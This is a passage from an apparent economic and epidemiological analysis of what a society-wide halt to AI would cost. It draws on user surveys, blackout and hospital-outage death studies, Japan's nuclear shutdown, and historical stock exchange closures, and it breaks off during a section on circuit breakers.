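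The article presented the $97 billion as the surplus for 2024, but that date may be too early. According to slides from a talk by Collis, the team surveyed 2,000 users at the end of 2024. But the full paper, *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026), dates the $98 to July 2025 and describes a December 2024 survey of only 502 people, in which the median user wanted 52 cents. If the paper is right, the article applied a 2025 value to the number of users in 2024, and the 2024 surplus was probably much lower.

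For the newer estimate, the team surveyed 1,908 American users in March 2026. It asked each of them whether they would give up all AI tools, naming ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot as examples, for one month from the next morning. Each person saw one of seven sums between $1 and $500. The team fitted a curve to the answers and calculated the mean from it:

$$\text{mean} = \int_0^{500} \left[\,1-\Lambda(\alpha+\beta \ln p)\,\right] dp$$

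*p* is the sum offered, α and β are numbers estimated from the answers, and Λ is an S-shaped function that turns them into the share of users who accept. The integral adds up the share who would refuse at each dollar amount. If every user refused offers below $20 and accepted offers above it, the integral would be $20.

| | *Wall Street Journal* article | July 2025 survey | March 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
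| Mean value of a month's access | $98 | $98 | $124.50 |
| American users | 82 million | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Surplus per year | $97 billion | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab estimated that the total had reached $183 billion by July 2026. All of the growth since March came from new users, and the average value per user fell slightly. No other group appears to have published a national estimate, so all the available figures come from one team asking much the same question.

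Valuations varied widely between users. The median user in March 2026 wanted only $11.48 for the month. If everyone wanted that amount, the annual surplus would be about $16 billion instead of $172 billion. Twelve percent of people turned down $500, and nobody knows how much they would have accepted. The formula counts each of them as wanting exactly $500, so they contribute about $60 of the $124.50 mean, or nearly half. If they really wanted $1,000 on average, the mean would rise to about $185.

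The total leaves out older users because the team multiplied by the number of users aged 18 to 64. Respondents may also not have thought about AI built into other products, such as search results. That AI could matter more to an ordinary user than chatbots do. If a halt took away 1 percent of the value that the 2019 survey found for search engines, each person would lose $175 a year, more than the $138 a year that the median user would want for giving up chatbots.

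### Hypothetical answers and the gap between buying and selling

Nobody in the AI surveys had to give up AI. Someone who would accept a real $50 to go without it for a month loses nothing by refusing a hypothetical $50, and might do so because refusing feels more principled or because the month sounds longer than it would be. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this bias but argue that it is probably similar in each survey, which makes the change between surveys more informative than the level in any one. That is a reasonable defence for tracking growth, but the cost of a halt depends on the level.

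In the 2019 experiments, Facebook users with money at stake wanted $37.76 a month, or about $450 a year, to give up the service. People in the hypothetical survey wanted less, $322 a year, to give up all social media. The experiments included only Facebook users and the survey did not, so the comparison tells us little about whether hypothetical answers are higher or lower than real ones.

A bigger difficulty is that people ask for much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. In *On the Willingness to Pay for social media/messenger services*, WhatsApp users said they would pay an average of €2.43 a month for a messaging service instead of giving the company their data. The students in the laboratory had wanted €536 a month to give WhatsApp up. Part of the gap comes from the questions. The WhatsApp users were judging a fair price, and people often name a low figure in protest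 when asked to pay for a free service. Income also limits what people can pay but not what they can ask for.

Willingness to accept seems the better measure for a halt, since a halt takes away something people already have. But both American power-cut surveys asked households what they would pay, so comparing them with the AI figures, which measure willingness to accept, will overstate AI's relative value. Even so, the average AI user valued AI at the equivalent of about $4 a day, while the average household in the ICE Calculator valued 24 hours of electricity at about $57.

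Researchers could find out what people would actually pay for AI by having them bid for it. In *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment with personalised AI assistants, participants bid for a weekly subscription to each of four assistants after talking to it. The researchers then chose one assistant at random, and anyone who had bid at least the cost of providing it got access at that cost, while everyone else got nothing. A bid couldn't change the price, so participants had no reason to bid more or less than the subscription was worth to them. A national survey could use the same method, and could repeat the Facebook experiment with chatbots to find out how much money people would actually accept to give them up.

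### When everybody loses the service together

The surveys ask each person about giving up AI while everyone else keeps it, but in a society-wide halt everyone would lose it at once. Research on social media shows that people can be worse off if they alone give up a service but better off if everyone does.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, describe a real-money experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students kept using it. They then repeated the question, telling students that everyone else taking part at their university would also be asked to deactivate. Finally, they asked what each student would pay, or want to be paid, for all the participants at the university, including themselves, to deactivate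 together. In the table, a minus sign means the average student would pay for the deactivation.

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student leaves | $55 | $47 |
| The student leaves, and others are asked to | $39 | $37 |
| All participants leave together, as valued by users | −$24 | −$6 |
| All participants leave together, as valued by users and non-users | −$43 | −$9 |

Students valued access highly when their friends had it, but the average user would have paid for the app to disappear from campus. The researchers call this a product market trap, in which people join to avoid being left out and each new member leaves non-members more left out. Among users of an app they wished did not exist, 76 percent on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for still using it.

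*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), an earlier draft, gives more detail on how the researchers made the collective choice believable. They promised to carry out the mass deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university. On average, participants put the chance of the Instagram deactivation at about 45 percent, and those who thought it likelier wanted the platforms gone even more. The study covered only students, and the researchers caution that the size of the effect probably differs in other groups.

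Some uses of AI could involve the same kind of trap. Suppose 100 people apply for a job with 10 interview places, and all of them use AI to polish their letters. Each has a 10 percent chance of an interview. If only one applicant lost AI, her chance might fall to 5 percent, so she could reasonably want $50 to give it up. If all 100 lost it, each would still have a 10 percent chance, and none would have that loss. A survey that asked each applicant about giving up AI alone would count the $50 loss 100 times.

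Losing AI can also be worse when everyone loses it at once. If only one person is cut off, she can have a friend ask their chatbot a question for her, or pay a translator at the usual rate. In a society-wide halt, the friend has no chatbot either, and translators are booked for weeks.

AI is probably closer to maps than to Instagram. When the team ran its experiment on map apps as a comparison, participants still placed a large positive value on having them when everyone would lose them. Only 5 percent said they would prefer a world without them. People mostly use chatbots for similar purposes, since 83 percent of the users surveyed in March 2026 said they used AI to find information. So consumers as a group are unlikely to be better off without AI, though their collective loss could be much smaller or larger than the sum of individual answers. Researchers could settle this with an AI survey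 that includes the second and third questions put to the students, asked about everyone in the respondent's town.

### Attachment to chatbots

Some people use chatbots for company, and a halt might feel to them like losing a friend. In the March 2026 survey, 22 percent of users said they used AI for self-expression, a category that covers chitchat, relationships, reflection, games and role play. They were 4.3 percentage points less likely than otherwise similar users to accept a given sum to give up AI. The evidence for this difference is weak, and it was smaller than the 6.4-point difference for people who used AI for technical help such as programming.

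That average covers everyone who ticked the box, including people who only play word games. Anyone with a deep attachment would probably have refused $500, and the estimate would then count them as wanting $500, even if they wanted much more. The surveys therefore don't measure well the loss to the people a halt would hurt most in this way.

A high valuation may also reflect a habit that does the user no good. Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave digital addiction out of their estimate. Someone who can't imagine a month without a chatbot might ask for hundreds of dollars to give it up, then feel better at the end of the month. Researchers could learn how often that happens by asking people again after a real month without AI, but not from a survey taken before a halt.

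### From a year to one day and to thirty days

Dividing the July 2026 total of $183 billion by 365 gives a loss of about $0.5 billion for one day, or about $15 billion for thirty days. This assumes that each day without a service causes the same loss, which the experiments with Facebook only partly support.

In the 2019 experiments, the median value people placed on two weeks of Facebook was 2.7 times the value of one week, and a month was worth 4.5 times as much as a week. The two-week figure supports Brynjolfsson and colleagues' interpretation that the loss grows faster than the time without Facebook, but the monthly figure is close to proportional because a month is about 4.3 weeks.

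Corrigan, Alhabash and colleagues (2018), in *How much is social media worth?*, tested shorter periods with real payments. At an American college, 122 people in groups of 10 to 12 bid the amount they would need to be paid to give up Facebook. The lowest bidder in each group left Facebook and received the second-lowest bid, so nobody could gain by inflating a bid. The average bid was $1.84 for an hour, $6.01 for a day, $15.73 for three days and $38.83 for a week. The researchers subtracted the one-hour bid from the others, treating it as payment for the bother of deactivating an account. That left $4.17 for a day and $37.00 for a week, or $5.29 a day, which suggests that people wanted more money for later days.

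The pattern depends on very few people. One participant wanted $1,500 for the week, which accounts for about $12 of the $38.83 average. Without the highest bid at each length, the net value is between $3.60 and $3.90 a day whether people leave for one day, three days or a week. Median bids per day don't rise with length either. For Facebook, dividing the total value by the number of days looks about right for absences of up to a week.

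Chatbots are probably easier to do without for a day. Messages from friends keep arriving while the user is away, but a question for a chatbot can usually wait until tomorrow, and some people will find the answer elsewhere. The one-day figure of $0.5 billion is therefore more likely too high than too low. If half of a day's use could wait without loss, the total loss would be about $0.25 billion. People with something due that day would be exceptions. The survey question also gave respondents until the next morning before they lost access, but a halt without notice would interrupt some users halfway through a task.

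A thirty-day halt matches the period people were asked about, so the division adds no error, but the survey answers themselves could be too high or too low. If users facing real money accepted a third less than they said they would, the loss would be about $10 billion. If the people who refused $500 really wanted $1,000 on average, it would be about $22 billion. The $15 billion estimate is probably too low for everything users would lose, because it also leaves out people over 64 and most embedded AI, although it could be too high if hypothetical answers greatly overstate what users would accept. Nearly half of the users surveyed also use AI for work, so an estimator has to subtract the part of their loss already counted as lost output before adding the two.

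## Deaths: evidence from blackouts and hospital outages

Lost output and consumer surplus leave out the people who would die during an AI halt. The closest evidence on deaths comes from power cuts, hospital computer failures, and Japan's shutdown of its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident.

### How researchers count excess deaths

Doctors rarely write "blackout" on a death certificate. If a woman dies of a heart attack after climbing twelve floors because the lift has stopped, her certificate will list a heart attack. Researchers therefore count excess deaths from all causes.

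Studies of excess deaths estimate the expected number of deaths, or baseline, from earlier years, allowing for factors such as season, temperature and public holidays. For example, if a region normally has 100 deaths a day in late April and a cold spell usually adds 5, then 115 deaths on the day of a power cut during a cold spell would mean an excess of 10. Without the adjustment for cold, the estimate would be 15.

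The count also depends on the window, which is the number of days over which researchers add up the deaths. Suppose 100 people normally die each day, but 110 die on each of the first two days after a power cut and 90 on each of the next two. The excess is 20 over two days and zero over four, because the power cut only brought some deaths forward, which epidemiologists call harvesting. A longer window captures the later dip, but it also includes days that the event barely affected, and random variation on those days can hide a real effect.

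Storms, heat and cold often cause power cuts, and they also kill people directly. To separate the two effects, *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* compared Florida nursing homes that lost power after Hurricane Irma with homes that kept it. In the homes that lost power, deaths were about 25 percent higher over the first seven days and about 10 percent higher over 30 days. If residents normally die at a steady rate, the 30-day figure represents more extra deaths than the seven-day figure, so the smaller percentage doesn't mean that the early deaths were only among residents who would have died soon anyway. The homes that lost power may also have had stronger winds, so the comparison probably removes most, but not all, of the storm's direct effect.

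### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025 the power failed across mainland Spain and Portugal for about ten hours, in mild weather. Officials confirmed eight deaths. In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) built three models from data on daily deaths between 2010 and 2024, tested them on the early months of 2025, and used the best one to predict deaths in the week of the blackout.

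Spain had an estimated 14 excess deaths on the day of the blackout, well within ordinary variation, and 167 over three days (95 percent interval 28 to 300). Portugal's three-day estimate was 6 (interval −65 to 73). The researchers could not tell whether the additional Spanish deaths happened a day or two after the blackout or were only recorded late.

Over the full week, Spain's estimated excess deaths fell to 72, with an interval of −202 to 319. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that harvesting (deaths brought forward by a few days) could plausibly explain the fall, but their figures by age fit this poorly. Women aged 85 and over accounted for 98 of the excess deaths in the first three days, and the estimate for them rose to 124 over the week. The total fell because deaths among younger people dropped below the baseline. It seems at least as likely that a week is too long a window to detect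 an effect of this size.

Spain's own monitoring system gave a similar but less certain total. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, estimated 147 excess deaths over three days, with an interval of −35 to 330. To check how unusual that was, they calculated the same three-day figure for 162 spring days across six years. The blackout ranked twelfth, so roughly one in fourteen ordinary spring days would start a three-day excess at least as large.

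García-García and colleagues found most of the excess deaths among people aged 65 to 84, while Konstantinoudis and Riou found most of them among those over 84. Konstantinoudis and Riou put the rise at 2.4 percent, which implies about 7,000 expected deaths in three days. But the monitoring system's baseline was about 3,500, which would make 167 excess deaths a rise of 4.8 percent. The national total is therefore more reliable than the age breakdown or the percentage.

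### New York, Texas and Puerto Rico

The blackout of August 2003 left New York City without power for parts of two days. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* reports that Anderson and Bell, using a statistical model of daily deaths, estimated about 90 excess deaths, a rise of 28 percent. That implies about 320 people would have died without the blackout. Konstantinoudis and Riou report that accidental deaths rose by 122 percent and other deaths by 25 percent. Together these figures suggest roughly a dozen extra deaths from accidents and nearly 80 from illness.

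Anderson and Bell suggested several causes for the deaths, including stairs, stopped subways, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies. People aged 65 to 74 had the largest increase in the risk of death. The risk stayed high for the rest of the month, whereas it would have fallen if the blackout had mainly killed people who were about to die anyway, an effect known as harvesting. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* puts the number of people affected by the blackout at over eight million, so the toll was about 11 deaths per million.

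In February 2021 a winter storm cut off electricity to millions of Texans for days in freezing weather. The state health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm, about two-thirds of them to the cold. BuzzFeed News compared deaths that week with the expected number and estimated about 700 excess deaths (range 426 to 978). In a state of about 29 million people, the two estimates amount to about 8 and 24 deaths per million. Neither separates deaths caused by the power cut from those the cold would have caused even with the power on.

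Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in September 2017, and restoring power took up to six months, or longer in some rural areas. The first official count was 64 deaths. A study for the Puerto Rican government raised it to 2,975, and a Harvard survey estimated 4,645, according to *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico*. *Many old people taking care of old people* reports another estimate of 1,205.

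The official count was so low mainly because Puerto Rico had not adopted the American protocol for certifying deaths that a disaster causes indirectly, according to *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*. The higher estimates differ because they are based on different data and baselines.

The Harvard team asked a sample of households about recent deaths and scaled the answers up to the whole island. This method does not rely on death certificates, but the sample contained few deaths, so the 95 percent interval was very wide, running from 793 to 8,498. That range includes both of the other estimates.

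The government's study used death records and adjusted for the many people who had left the island. If an island normally has 2,500 deaths a month and records 2,800 after a storm, the excess is 300. But if 5 percent of the population has left, the remaining population would normally have only about 2,375 deaths, so the excess is 425. Over six months, the excess would total 1,800 without the adjustment and 2,550 with it. Anyone estimating deaths from an AI halt would face a similar problem if the halt led people to move.

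Each death rate in the table is the toll divided by the area's whole population. For Spain, that population is the 55 million people in the Iberian study minus about 10 million in mainland Portugal.

| Event | Time without power | Excess deaths | Deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal, 2025 | About 10 hours | 6 (−65 to 73) | 0.6 (−6.5 to 7.3) |
| Spain, 2025 | About 10 hours | 167 (28 to 300) | 3.7 (0.6 to 6.7) |
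| New York City, 2003 | Up to two days | About 90 | 11 |
| Texas, 2021 | Up to several days | 246 (official count) to about 700 | 8 to 24 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | Up to six months or more | 2,975 (other estimates 1,205 to 4,645) | About 1,000 (400 to 1,550) |

Deaths per million were more than 250 times higher in Puerto Rico than in Spain. Puerto Rico's longer blackout accounts for some of the gap, but the hurricane also destroyed roads, water supplies and clinics. An AI halt wouldn't damage any of these, so Puerto Rico is a poor guide to how many people even a very long halt would kill.

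### When hospital computers fail

Hospital outages are closer to an AI halt than blackouts are, because the building keeps its electricity and loses its software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, including many in hospitals. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning the internet addresses of American hospitals every few hours to detect cyberattacks, so they could see which services stopped responding (*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, 2025).

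The researchers found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals with data, or 34 percent. They then tried to identify what 1,098 of the failed services did. At least 239 dealt directly with patients, including fetal monitors, systems for viewing scans and portals for transferring patients between hospitals. Another 169, such as staff rotas, helped to run the hospital, and most of the rest were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify. Of the hospital services whose recovery they timed, about 58 percent came back within six hours and 8 percent took more than 48 hours.

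Tully and colleagues did not measure what happened to patients. They observed the systems from outside, so they could not tell whether staff had found a way around a failure. Their figures show how widely the effects of one faulty component can spread, but an estimator can't use them to calculate deaths.

Research on ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment to unlock them, does measure deaths. *Hacked to Pieces*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, links 74 attacks on 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 to the records of Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. The number of patients fell by 17 to 25 percent in the first week of an attack and recovered within about three weeks. Revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44 percent, and 26 percent fewer emergency patients arrived by ambulance.

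Comparing death rates before and during an attack would be misleading, because an attacked hospital sends some patients elsewhere. The researchers therefore focused on people who were already in hospital when the attack began. These patients are sicker than average, because people with longer stays are more likely to be in hospital on any given day. To allow for this, they made the same comparison at hospitals that had not been attacked.

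Suppose 3.3 percent of patients whose stays ended in the weeks before an attack died in hospital, at both attacked and other hospitals. Among patients in hospital on the day of the attack, 6 percent died at the other hospitals and 7.2 percent at the attacked ones. The effect of the attack is then 1.2 percentage points, the difference between 7.2 and 6.

That is also the size of the larger of the two main estimates in this early version of the paper, which comes from comparing attacked hospitals with hospitals attacked later. Comparing them with other hospitals in the same state gave an estimate of 0.77 percentage points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. These estimates amount to 8 to 12 more deaths in hospital per 1,000 patients affected by an attack. In the 31 most disruptive attacks, the increase was 13 to 19 per 1,000.

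The journal version, *Hacked to Pieces* by Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), uses hospitals attacked at least five weeks later as the comparison. Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026) quotes its main result, a rise of 34 to 38 percent in deaths in hospital. That percentage should be read with caution, because the earlier version measured the rise against patients discharged before the attack, who were healthier. In the example above, a rise of 1.2 percentage points is 36 percent of 3.3 but only 20 percent of the 6 percent who would have died without an attack. The rise in percentage points is therefore the better figure for an estimate.

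McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital, a measure that appears to include deaths in the hospital itself. This may be because some patients died slightly earlier than they otherwise would have, or died in hospital instead of at home. A rise of one percentage point is also harder to detect over 30 days, because more people die in that time anyway. The evidence that attacks kill patients is therefore suggestive, and weaker than the headline percentage implies.

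Neighbouring hospitals took in almost all the displaced emergency patients, and the researchers found no extra deaths there. A society-wide halt would affect those hospitals too. The WannaCry virus came closer to that in 2017, when it infected more than 80 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service, which diverted ambulances, cancelled operations and delayed cancer care, according to *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*.

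### Japan's nuclear shutdown

Japan's response to the Fukushima accident is a rare case in which researchers have estimated how many people a precautionary halt killed. After the meltdowns of March 2011, Japan stopped its other reactors one by one, and by May 2012 none was running. Nuclear power had supplied about 30 percent of the country's electricity. Power companies replaced it with imported fossil fuels and raised their prices.

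Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, tested whether cold weather killed more people in regions where electricity prices had risen more. Between January 2011 and December 2014, prices rose by 38 percent in the Tokyo region, which had relied heavily on nuclear power, and by 14 percent in Okinawa, which had none. Households cut their electricity use one to two months after a price rise, especially in winter, when many rely on electric heating.

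One study estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28 percent of Japan's population. Scaling this up to the whole country gives over 4,500 deaths, or about 35 per million people over four years. The study found little effect in hot weather.

For comparison, Neidell and colleagues cite a projection that radiation from the accident will eventually kill about 130 people. In the abstract of an earlier draft, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), they concluded that the decision to stop nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident. They left that sentence out of the published abstract but kept the comparison in the article.

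The comparison has two problems. First, the figure of 130 leaves out deaths from the evacuation, and the Fukushima authorities have certified more than 2,000 deaths from the hardships that followed the disaster. It is debatable which side of the comparison those deaths belong on, because the evacuation was itself a precaution. Second, the accident had already happened when the other reactors stopped, so the shutdown could only prevent a later one. The fair test is whether the shutdown prevented more deaths than it caused, which a comparison with the past accident doesn't show.

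He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, question how the shutdown caused deaths. They argue that prices explain only 10 to 30 percent of the fall in electricity use. They attribute most of the fall to government campaigns that asked regions to cut summer consumption by up to 15 percent and told households to set air conditioners to 28°C. By comparing regions with different targets, they estimate that the campaigns led to about 7,710 premature deaths a year, or 60 per million people, mostly in hot weather.

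Adding the two estimates together could count some deaths twice, because regions that had relied on nuclear power tended to get both the larger price rises and the higher savings targets. The teams disagree about whether cold or heat caused most of the deaths, but they agree that people died because they used less electricity, even though Japan had largely replaced the lost supply.

An AI halt could have the same kind of delayed effect. Suppose a clinic manages without AI by having doctors type their own notes, so each doctor sees 18 patients a day instead of 20. Nobody dies immediately, but over three months the clinic sees 10 percent fewer patients, and a few of those it turns away may have early signs of cancer. An estimate that counted deaths only until the AI returned would miss any that later resulted from delayed diagnosis.

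### Routes to death that an AI halt would share

Blackouts kill in several ways that an AI halt would not. Four of the eight confirmed deaths in Spain and Portugal came from fires or from carbon monoxide, a gas given off by generators and heaters that burn fuel indoors. During an AI halt, people would still have electric light and heating, and lifts, water pumps and home ventilators would still work. The death tolls in the table are therefore too high for an AI halt that leaves the electricity on.

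A halt could still cause blackout deaths by disrupting grid control. Grid operators use machine learning to forecast demand, and some may rely on it for more. If a halt covered this software, operators would probably return to older forecasting methods and keep more power stations in reserve, which would raise costs without causing deaths. A serious mistake could still cause a blackout, but exempting grid software would remove most of this risk at little cost.

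A halt could cause deaths more directly by slowing emergency dispatch. Suppose a region of 10 million people has 50 cardiac arrests a day that ambulance crews try to treat, and 10 percent of the patients survive. If AI chooses which ambulance to send, and crews arrive a minute later without it, survival might fall to 9 percent. That is one extra death every two days, or 0.35 per million people in a week. A 3 percent chance that the halt also caused a blackout as deadly as New York's would add about the same number of expected deaths.

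The ransomware studies are the best guide to the effects of losing AI triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. In the earlier example of a hospital without AI, a stroke patient's scan could wait about four hours. But an attacked hospital loses far more than its AI, because doctors may be unable to open any records or scans. The ransomware figure of 8 to 12 deaths per 1,000 patients is therefore probably well above what an AI halt would cause in a hospital today. The gap would narrow if hospitals came to depend on AI to write records, check doses and watch monitors, or if every hospital in a region lost its AI at once and ambulances had nowhere better to go.

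Problems with drug supply would probably take longer to appear, because pharmacies and wholesalers that use AI to forecast orders would still have stock, and staff could reorder by hand. Prescriptions could be delayed sooner where insurers use AI to approve them. A three-day delay is almost certainly harmless for cholesterol tablets but may be dangerous for insulin. An inventory of AI systems should therefore record which drugs an approval system covers and whether a pharmacist can override it.

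### Lives a halt might save

An AI halt might save some lives. Software that prioritizes scans sometimes puts an urgent one at the back of the queue, and radiologists reading scans in order of arrival would reach that patient sooner. Cutting off chatbots could hurt people who depend on them in a crisis but help people whom a chatbot was encouraging to harm themselves, and it isn't clear which group is larger.

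Less medical treatment doesn't always mean more deaths. McGlave and colleagues cite research on heart patients admitted while many senior cardiologists were away at national conferences. These patients were less likely to get intensive treatment, but no more likely to die. The paper also cites research in which death rates fell in weeks when inspectors visited a hospital unannounced, presumably because staff took more care. Doctors who know that the AI is off might also check their work more closely, at least for a few days. But Gruber and Kleiner found that deaths rose sharply during nurses' strikes, when hospitals were short of staff.

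Excess deaths are already net of any lives saved, but an estimator who adds up the deaths from each cause has to subtract lives saved separately. The estimator should subtract only lives saved from AI's ordinary mistakes, because avoiding the harm that the halt is meant to prevent counts as its benefit.

National death counts might not show how many people a halt killed. The interval around Spain's three-day estimate was about 180 deaths either side, so a halt that killed 100 people there would look the same as one that killed nobody. Counting could also be slow, since the 2025 blackout interrupted Spain's electronic death reports for several days. Comparing hospitals would work better, as it did for ransomware, but a society-wide halt would leave no hospitals with working AI to compare. Researchers could instead compare hospitals that relied heavily on AI with hospitals that hardly used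 it, if someone had recorded each hospital's AI use before the halt.

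## Suspending algorithmic trading: evidence from closed exchanges

Computer programs place most of the orders on large stock exchanges, so a halt that covered them would affect financial markets within seconds. The best evidence on what would follow comes from past exchange closures, both deliberate and accidental.

### What trading algorithms do

A trading algorithm is a program that decides when to buy or sell, at what price, or both. Some quote prices, for example by offering to buy a share at $99.99 and sell it at $100.01, which earns the two-cent gap (the bid-ask spread) whenever a buyer and a seller both arrive. Others carry out large orders, for example by selling a pension fund's million shares 2,000 at a time so that no single sale moves the price much. Others manage risk by hedging. If a bank's shareholdings grow too large, a program can sell futures (contracts to trade later at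 a price agreed today) so that the bank loses less if the market falls.

If trading algorithms stopped, markets would lose liquidity, the ability to trade quickly at close to the current price. They would also lose price discovery, the process by which trading turns news into prices.

The most dangerous effect of suspending algorithmic trading may be that funds cannot raise cash to meet margin calls. Suppose a fund holds futures that lose $1 million for every 1 percent fall in share prices. If prices fall 4 percent, it owes the clearing house $4 million, often by the next morning. Normally it would sell $4 million of bonds in minutes. If nobody is quoting prices for bonds, it has to borrow, accept a very low price or default. When many funds sell at very low prices on the same day, they push prices down further, which leads to more margin calls.

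Many trading programs follow fixed rules and would keep running in a halt limited to machine learning. A cost estimate therefore needs two cases, one in which only the learned models stop and one in which all automated trading stops. Exchange closures are mainly evidence about the second case, which is much more serious. Trading volume has fallen during ChatGPT outages, so some trading also depends on investors' use of chatbots.

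Stopping trading programs while an exchange stays open could be worse than closing the exchange. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares dropped about 9 percent in 13 minutes and recovered within minutes. About 14 percent of securities fell more than 10 percent, and some traded at one penny, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). American regulators later found that many automated systems had paused as prices fell. A government that switched off trading programs would probably want to close the exchanges first.

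### Four planned closures

| Closure | Reason | Length | Prices on reopening | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1914 | Outbreak of war, feared selling from Europe | About four and a half months | Dow up 4.4% | Wider spreads on a street market |
| United States, 1933 | Bank runs | A week for banks, slightly longer for the stock exchange | Dow up 15.3% | Hard to separate from the banking crisis |
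| New York, 2001 | Attacks of 11 September | Four trading days | Dow down 7.1%, S&P 500 down 4.9% | Hard to separate from the attacks |
| Moscow, 2022 | Sanctions after the invasion of Ukraine | Almost a month | Main index up about 4% | Hard to separate from sanctions and war |

The 1914 closure has the best data. The New York Stock Exchange closed on 31 July, and most observers thought the aim was to stop Europeans from selling their American shares all at once. Silber (2003), in *What Happened to Liquidity When World War I Shut the NYSE?*, points out that the Treasury secretary had suggested closing that morning, and that the government wanted the new Federal Reserve banks in place before trading resumed.

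Within two weeks, brokers were trading the same shares for cash on New Street, behind the exchange. The exchange forbade its members to help them and persuaded the leading newspapers not to print their prices. The exchange's committee had saved clippings from a theatre and horse-racing paper, in which Silber found quotations for 71 shares. The average spread was 2.47 percent, up from 1.34 percent before the closure. Prices were about 2.5 percent below the last official close during September and just under 9 percent below it in late October, when the war news was worse.

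The closure affected trading volume far more than prices. New Street handled 8,000 to 12,000 shares a day that autumn, compared with about 250,000 a day in the same stocks on the exchange before it closed. At an assumed $70 a share, the wider spread cost those who traded roughly $4,000 a day in total. Owners who couldn't sell probably lost much more, but nobody recorded what they would have paid to trade.

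People outside the market also used its prices. Henry Noble, the exchange's president, wrote in *The New York Stock Exchange in the Crisis* (1915) that closing the cotton exchanges had left growers with no reliable way to value their crop. By his account, nobody opposed reopening them, although agitators had spent years demanding that the government abolish them.

The Dow closed at 71.42 before the shutdown and at 74.56 on the day share trading resumed in December, according to MeasuringWorth's *Daily Closing Values of the Dow Jones Average in the United States*. Some lists show a 24 percent fall that day only because Dow Jones later switched the index to a different set of shares. In a passage quoted in *The stock market crash*, Noble explained that the exchange had set minimum prices to prevent a panic. The rise in the average suggests that these minimums weren't holding up the prices of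 most shares.

The 1933 bank closure helped end a panic. In the month before President Roosevelt closed every bank on 6 March, Americans withdrew $1.78 billion in cash, increasing the currency they held by more than 30 percent. Silber (2009), in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*, argues that the reopening worked because a new law and the Federal Reserve's promise of unlimited currency in effect insured deposits in full. By the end of March, people had returned two-thirds of the cash. Other economists credit the later rise in share prices to Roosevelt's plans to raise inflation, but Silber notes that they leave out the jump on 15 March, the first day of trading after the closure.

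Three weeks earlier, Michigan had tried a smaller closure to save one Detroit bank. This set off a rush for cash across the country because customers elsewhere reasonably feared that their own banks would be next. An order to shut down one company's AI could similarly lead traders to prepare for the loss of the others.

When the New York Stock Exchange reopened on 17 September 2001, more than 2.3 billion shares changed hands, a record at the time, and the Dow fell 684.81 points, according to CNNMoney (2001). The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that foreign markets had fallen by about as much while New York was closed. The four-day closure therefore seems to have delayed the fall without adding much to it.

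Moscow's stock market stopped trading at the end of February 2022, after the main index had lost a third of its value in one day. While it was closed, Russian shares traded in London lost almost all their value before that market suspended them too. Moscow reopened on 24 March with only 33 companies' shares, and prices rose. The rise is poor evidence of what investors thought the companies were worth, because foreigners could not sell, the authorities had banned short selling (betting on a fall), and a state fund stood ready to buy.

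The change in prices on reopening mostly reflects news that arrived during the closure and any restrictions on trading, so it doesn't measure what the closure cost. None of these closures tested the hardest part of an AI halt, which would be reopening with people doing work that programs normally do. A substitute market would probably form elsewhere. About 35 brokers were enough to run the New Street market, and today's equivalent could be a foreign firm whose algorithms are still running.

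As a rough estimate, if investors trade $500 billion of shares a day and pay 0.02 percent each time to cross half the spread, a halt that triples that cost would make them pay an extra $200 million a day. Part of this is a transfer to the people quoting prices, who would charge more for taking on more risk. The estimate leaves out trades that never happen and margin calls that funds can't meet, so it is a lower bound on the disruption to finance.

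### Circuit breakers and the rush to sell

Exchanges also stop trading for short periods under rules they set in advance. American exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow fell 22.6 percent in a day. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 percent. These two halts don't apply after 3:25 p.m., but a 20 percent fall at any time ends trading for the day.

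The index crossed the 7 percent threshold four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after the opening | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

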